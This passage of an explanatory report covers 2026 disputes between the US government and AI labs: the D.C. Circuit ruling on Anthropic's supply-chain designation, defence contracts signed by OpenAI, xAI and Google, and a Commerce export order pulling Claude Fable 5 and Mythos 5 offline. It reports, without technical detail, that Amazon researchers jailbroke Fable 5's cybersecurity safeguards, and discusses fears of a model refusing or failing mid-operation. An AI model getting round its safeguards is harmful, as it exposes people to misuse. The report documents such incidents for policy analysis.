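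The answer matters a great deal to other labs because their independence depends mostly on being able to refuse terms. If Katsas is right, the First Amendment stops the government from punishing a company for arguing in favour of AI safety, but not from acting against a company that refuses a term the government considers essential. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), written soon after the designations, had already argued that refusing a contract term is not speech, even if a company speaks when it explains the refusal. It compares Anthropic to employers with religious objections to paying for contraception, who relied mainly on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act instead of free speech. A lab that objects for safety reasons has no equivalent law.

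### What the ruling means for safety training

When a lab trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons, it deliberately shapes how the model operates so that some users cannot get what they ask for. Under Katsas's reading, this can count as manipulating a product to deny its function. His opinion cites this example and Anthropic's "constitution", the principles the company uses to train Claude to weigh helpfulness against harm and to respect privacy and political freedom.

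The training does not automatically make a lab a supply chain risk. An agency head must still determine that excluding the lab is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure will do. But the majority did not demand much explanation of why less intrusive measures would fail, so a lab's protection depends heavily on whether the agency head wants to use the power.

All the leading American labs train their models to refuse some requests, but Anthropic differed in also refusing the clause. Another lab could reduce its own risk by accepting whatever terms the Department proposes, or by supplying a military version that refuses less. Either choice would loosen its safeguards, even if the government never asked it to change its training. The ruling may also make labs less open, because Katsas relied on Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude, and a competitor's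 lawyers might reasonably advise publishing less.

Trained restrictions are a problem for the military, perhaps a more serious one than the usage policy. Officers can read a contract, but they cannot find out everything a model will refuse by inspecting its weights. Unexpected refusals can come from well-meant training as easily as from sabotage. The majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

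On the technology, the two rulings differ mainly over how far testing can solve this problem. According to the record before Lin, the Department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks. The government did not show that these tests were inadequate, and it controls when it adopts a new version. But no tests cover everything that can happen in a war, and the D.C. Circuit was willing to let the Secretary decide that the remaining uncertainty was too great. If that uncertainty justifies excluding Claude, it would justify excluding every other model too, since the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no worse in this respect.

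### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have struck down the designation because section 4713 did not authorise it, so she did not discuss free speech. She argued that "manipulate" in the statute means something intentionally subversive and deceptive, because it appears alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress had not meant the section to cover a contractor's honest enforcement of limits that the government dislikes.

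She also wrote that Anthropic's likely replacement would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated ...". Under the majority's reading, the law could apply to a company because it told its customer exactly what its product would not do.

The text partly supports each side. The 2010 law used the word "adversary", but Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted to cover more people. But if "manipulate" includes every deliberate design choice that limits a product, the words about sabotage and malice add almost nothing, and nearly any software with a safety feature fits the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argues that Congress's statements when it passed the law point to different threats.

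### Appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the Department declined to comment on pending litigation. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the request was backed by Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, along with former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians.

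The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to do so, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation remains in force until the full court or the Supreme Court acts.

The San Francisco case may also continue. The government appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal her August ruling too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as ongoing in November. Neither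 side had announced a settlement by early December, nine months after Michael wrote that they were very close to one.

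## The defence contracts OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI, xAI and Google all faced the demand that Anthropic refused, because Hegseth's January memorandum covered every AI contract the Department signed. Between February and April 2026, all three accepted an "any lawful use" clause for work on classified networks. Their contracts differ in what limits they keep alongside that clause and in whether the company can enforce those limits.

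OpenAI, xAI and Google, like Anthropic, had each signed a prototype agreement with the Department in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, explains that these were "other transactions", which are exempt from the usual federal purchasing rules. When the government buys commercial software, the vendor's usage policy applies by default and officials must negotiate any broader use. Other transactions have no default terms, so a lab gets only the limits it negotiates.

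### Who signed, and on what terms

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first to accept. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement on 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Until then, Claude had been the only model on the military's classified systems. The text of xAI's classified agreement is not public.

OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out.

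Google followed on 27 April by amending its existing contract. The wording was leaked to The Information, and Reuters could not verify it, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The parties reportedly agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But Google gets no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

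Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google would therefore have to remove a safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He found no such duty in the public part of OpenAI's contract, but warned that OpenAI had disclosed less of its contract and that other clauses might weaken its assurances.

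Google still turns down some military work. In February it left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. It can choose which projects to join, but seems to have given up most control over how the military uses Gemini once it joins.

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies "for lawful operational use". Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (by then xAI's parent company), Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies were still finalising the details.

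| Company | Date in 2026 | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Control over safeguards | Who judges a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February | None public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI | 27 February, with new terms announced on 2 March | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | The government first; OpenAI says it could terminate |
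| Google | 27 April | System "should not be used for" either purpose without appropriate human oversight (reported) | Google must adjust filters on request (reported) | The government, with no Google veto over lawful decisions (reported) |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | By 1 May | None public | Not public | Not public |

### What OpenAI wrote into its contract

On the day he signed the agreement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system.

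The contract language OpenAI published is narrower. It allows the Department to use the system for all lawful purposes, and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department writes its own policy, so it might be able to weaken this ban without OpenAI's consent. The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" existing authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

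OpenAI says the contract fixes these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes to them could not loosen its limits. Tillipman found only limited support for this in the published text, which gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for the surveillance laws.

Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even if the law allowed them, while OpenAI's original text mostly committed the military to obeying the law. The two approaches differ when a use is lawful but the company objects to it. Data brokers, for example, sell records of people's phone locations, what they read online and how they spend money. A military analyst could buy these records for a whole city and ask a model to list everyone who had attended a protest, with their employers and debts. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can lawfully buy such data and feed it to AI systems, even though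 this amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

Anthropic's limit would have ruled this out. OpenAI's original text probably would not have, because it covered only private information and tied the ban to existing law. Under Google's reported terms, the analyst should not do this, but Google could not veto it if it were lawful.

A contractual promise to obey the law still has some value. OpenAI could not normally sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but Tillipman points out that it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement.

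Critics quickly noticed the gap, and Altman asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. The language OpenAI announced on 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet signed it.

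The new language appears to forbid the analyst's request, which brings OpenAI close to one of the limits Anthropic had demanded. A Pentagon official told Axios that this showed the dispute was never about mass surveillance. The Department said it objected to a private company deciding what the military may do, and OpenAI's wording leaves much of that decision to the government.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies two weak points in the ban. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which the Department could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The word "intentionally" may exclude information about Americans that a model finds while doing something else, such as looking for a foreign agent.

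If the two sides disagreed, officers would act on the government's reading first, and any formal dispute might take months or years. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a violation, but that would not prevent the violation, and termination might not be possible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

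### Hosting, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI argues that its technical safeguards protect its red lines better than a usage policy alone. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI operates a "safety stack" around the models that includes classifiers, which are programs that check how people are using them. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the military.

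If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI could block a forbidden request before the model answered. Anthropic had no comparable control over Claude after delivery. Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control might constrain the military more than the clauses Anthropic wanted.

Cloud hosting is a weaker protection against autonomous weapons than OpenAI implies. It keeps the model off the weapon, but a model in a data centre can still choose targets for a weapon elsewhere. During the American campaign in Iran, Claude reportedly proposed targets through software from the defence contractor Palantir.

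The public text also does not settle what happens if OpenAI's filters block a lawful use, since one clause permits all lawful purposes while OpenAI claims full discretion over its filters. In his memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications, which suggests the Department would say the lawful purposes clause prevails. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which does not sound like a contractual right. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling against Anthropic makes OpenAI's position less secure, because a filter that a supplier can update at any time arguably fits the majority's idea of manipulation even better than training does.

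Documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit support parts of OpenAI's account. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment dated 27 February that lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The documents released for xAI and Google contain no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet released their classified agreements.

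Another document shows that the Department wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version of the same amendment.

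It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording, but the evidence shows that the Department wanted to loosen the model's own behaviour as well as the usage policy. Google's reported obligation to adjust its filters would serve the same aim.

### What employees did

On 26 February, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that it urged both companies to stand together and refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Nearly 900 people eventually signed it, according to Fortune (2026), and some employees of rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal in early March.

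OpenAI's terms changed within three days of signing. The pressure came from staff and also from users, who were boycotting ChatGPT, and Claude had reached the top of Apple's App Store. Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. The new language evidently did not satisfy everyone, since Kalinowski resigned after it appeared.

Google's employees had less success. Nearly 600 signed a letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called its terms "shameful". Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, and there has been no report of it changing the contract. DeepMind's British staff then sought union recognition over the company's military work. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK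 staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that the company declined voluntary recognition on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

In 2018, by contrast, a petition and several resignations led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry. Google could also point to other companies that had accepted the same terms and to the consequences for the one that had refused.

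Secrecy probably helped Google too. OpenAI published some of its clauses, so lawyers, customers and its own staff could criticise the specific wording. According to a DeepMind researcher, Google never clearly told its employees that it was negotiating, and some did not know about the deal even after it was signed.

### Whether signing or refusing gave a lab more influence

OpenAI justified signing by arguing that a lab can limit how the military uses AI only if it works with the military. It also said it hoped to calm the dispute between the government and the labs, and it asked the Department to offer every lab the same terms and to settle with Anthropic.

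The results were mixed. OpenAI got the surveillance amendment and, if its account is right, kept "minimal refusal rates" out of the contract. But the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the day after OpenAI announced the amendment. Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's contract did not set a minimum for the industry. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI's staff or filters have ever stopped a military use, and Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

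The argument against refusing is that a limit achieves nothing if the customer can buy the same capability elsewhere. Altman expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want". xAI had accepted the Department's terms before Anthropic's deadline, and nine weeks after it the Department had agreements with eight companies. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and wanted "diversity of supply".

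Replacing Claude in practice took longer. Defence officials had admitted it would be very difficult, and the military reportedly kept using Claude in Iran after the ban. The May announcement gave no date for when the new models would be available on classified networks. Even on GenAI.mil, the Department's unclassified platform, ChatGPT and Grok did not join Google's Gemini until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's refusal therefore probably delayed and inconvenienced the Department without ruling out the disputed uses.

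The refusal also seems to have strengthened a competitor's contract. Without the public fight over Anthropic's two limits, far fewer people would have examined OpenAI's surveillance clause, and Altman might not have reopened it. But Anthropic was the only supplier on classified systems when the dispute began. Later refusers will lack that advantage, because with eight suppliers the Department can more easily replace any one of them.

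Labs that do no defence work may soon face the same demand. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a vendor's discretionary policies. A law limiting surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind the Department whichever company supplied the model, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported little movement towards one when Google signed.

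## The export order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered safe enough to offer. Both models stayed offline for more than two weeks. The Department of War had earlier pressed labs to loosen their limits, but this order is the clearest American case of a government forcing a lab to be more cautious than it had chosen to be.

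### The 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that redirected requests resembling hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme that month.

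Before Fable 5 launched, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

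Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". That included foreigners living in the United States, some of them Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

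The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, and export law gives the Commerce Department no obvious power to stop an American company from selling a service to American citizens. But the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. A lab that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

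Talks followed almost every day. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies. Their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, could also use it again. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

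The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mostly about who used the technology, because it could approve a hundred organisations by name but not Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users.

### Why a letter was enough

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations. Most controls are public rules that cover every exporter of a listed item, but BIS can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that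 the government doesn't publish them.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a BIS regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which lets the bureau require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries.

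The department needed no new rule because both provisions let it act by notifying a single company. It needed no hearing because U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally makes agencies consult the public on new rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. The exemption doesn't cover penalties, so Anthropic could have obtained a formal hearing by disobeying the order and waiting for the department to fine it. A company can still ask a court to decide whether officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't argue, as it ordinarily could, that a decision was unreasonable on the evidence.

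The department also did not have to publish its evidence. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk of military-intelligence use but did not explain how he had reached that conclusion. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters also don't need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

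Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but under the military-intelligence regulation officials start from a presumption of refusal. The company's practical way to get the models back online was to negotiate with the people who had issued the order.

The order had some legal weaknesses. The interim power applies to technology that the government has already identified as emerging, and the process for identifying it includes a period for public comment. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it, and asked whether other labs would receive the same treatment.

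The regulation also concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. The government could answer that a ban limited to China would achieve little, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on every online service.

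### Is using a model an export?

When someone abroad sends a prompt to Claude, they receive only the answer, and the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, as long as the provider transferred no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

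The department also relied on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Russian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model doesn't fit this definition, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to meet the definition.

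The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing it. The Harvard essay argues that this reply would probably not persuade a court, because engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving a foreigner the finished program does not count as a deemed export.

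Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He considered the legal basis "plausible", unlike that of the Pentagon's supply chain designation. Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as controlled technology, but a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who could fix the safeguards. A broader argument is that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information someone needed to build an attack tool that export law already restricts. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not any particular kind of answer.

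No court has ruled on the legal theory behind the order, so the government can use it again. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that sells software to lawyers, sued on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who lost access to a model its product relied on. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that the company dropped the case after access returned. Anthropic had sued over the supply chain designation within a week, but it did not join this case.

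### How serious was the finding?

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The fear was plausible, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has the same capability behind its safeguards. If those safeguards failed badly, anyone with a subscription might be able to use it.

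David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's version of events on X the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a flaw that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, and wanted to end the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem.

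Anthropic disputed almost all of this. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen evidence of only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

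Much of the dispute is about what counts as a failure. In the industry, a jailbreak is any method of getting past a model's safeguards, whether it reveals something trivial or dangerous. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who got past them would usually still be far from anything dangerous. It argued that the Amazon finding was such a case. It had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, but no tester had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that if a minor jailbreak justified a recall, no lab could release a new model.

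Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, but some support comes from inside the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is fair, the department's own experts did not consider the original safeguards weak. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the same centre.

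More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, some from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort, according to SC Media. The signatories worried that defenders would lose a valuable tool while attackers went on using other models.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the disagreement as a choice between two tests. Officials could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something the adversary can't get elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. The order is hard to defend under the first test, because other models could reproduce the finding. But Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks the second test deserves more credit than critics give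 it, because nobody can take back a capability after it has spread.

The strongest argument for the order is that, on 12 June, officials knew one group had got past the safeguards within days of launch and could reasonably wonder what the next group would find. That would justify a short pause while experts checked the extent of the problem. It doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had a model with fewer safeguards and didn't need a jailbreak.

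Concern about particular users would explain that better. Semafor reported that the government worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a separate, single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. If these worries were the main reason for the order, it would fit the military-intelligence regulation much better than the public story about a jailbreak suggests, and Anthropic would have spent the first days of the dispute answering the wrong accusation.

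### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion. The company would look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models.

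Anthropic's own announcement has more detail. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to:

- give chosen government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests before a broad release;
- notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication;
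- set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing;
- work with officials and competitors towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation on testing models before release. Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms Anthropic agreed with the department remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how far they go beyond that cooperation.

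Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, even though it had described what it was blocking as routine defensive work. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would presumably score very low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same thing. If the government adopts the scale, it will have accepted much of Anthropic's argument against the June order. Anthropic also started a programme for outside researchers to report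 possible jailbreaks and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

The commitment on future releases probably matters most for Anthropic's independence. Working with officials on standards is not the same as obeying them, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for deciding when either has happened, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A disagreement over how to test the next model could therefore lead the government to force the current one offline.

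### The allies' loss of access

The order treated close allies and adversaries alike. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, lost access to the new models while still evaluating them. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the order took that access away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Every organisation that Lutnick cleared on 26 June was American. Leaders at the G7 summit in France that month discussed a scheme for giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models, but Washington would still decide which countries qualified.

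This is a serious problem for any government that wants to use these models to protect hospitals or power grids. An official in Washington can cut it off within hours, even if it has a contract with Anthropic and good relations with the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access, run more AI systems on their own computers and keep open-weight models in reserve, which an export order can't remove once a country has downloaded them.

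The reserve would be weaker than what they lost, though. British and American government testers gave Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 a set of 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser component. It gained full control in none of them, while the best closed models did so in about 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. The results partly support the government's concern about Mythos, since they show that adversaries couldn't download an equally capable model.

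### Security measure or political leverage?

The first reason to suspect a political motive is the timing. The order came three months after the Department of War had blacklisted Anthropic, while the two sides were still in court. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. The final letter went to Brown instead of Amodei, whom administration officials had criticised for months. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on X that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is an odd word to use if the only issue was a flaw in a classifier.

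Other facts point to a security motive. The warning came from Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and had no obvious interest in hurting it. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily before issuing the order. If they had wanted an excuse to damage the company, they could have objected to Fable 5 before launch, while they were testing it. They lifted the order less than three weeks later in exchange for commitments that, as far as anyone knows, concerned security, not autonomous weapons or surveillance. OpenAI also limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models that month at the government's request, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic.

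The evidence fits a real security concern that officials handled more harshly because they already distrusted the company. Anthropic may have contributed to this. After a trusted partner described a serious flaw and Amodei refused to act, the administration had some reason to think he wasn't taking it seriously. But the government had given Amodei a 90-minute deadline and no details, and it had recently tried to drive away his customers.

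The order gave officials leverage over Anthropic, even if they acted in good faith. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market flotation weeks earlier, and few investors would want shares in a company whose best product the government could turn off at any time. The company needed a quick settlement much more than the government did. A court case might have taken months, during which rivals could have won over its customers.

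Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to stop dangerous releases. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay that month, along with outside experts to assess the risk and protection against favouritism. The June order gave the government the power without either safeguard. Someone who thinks labs release models too quickly might welcome the result, since the state made a company stop and strengthen its defences. But officials could have used the same procedure to punish a lab for an unrelated quarrel, and the public would have seen much the same thing, a private letter with a claim about national security and no evidence.

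In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab cooperate with the voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate.

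## Chip export licences: G42, Nvidia and Moonshot

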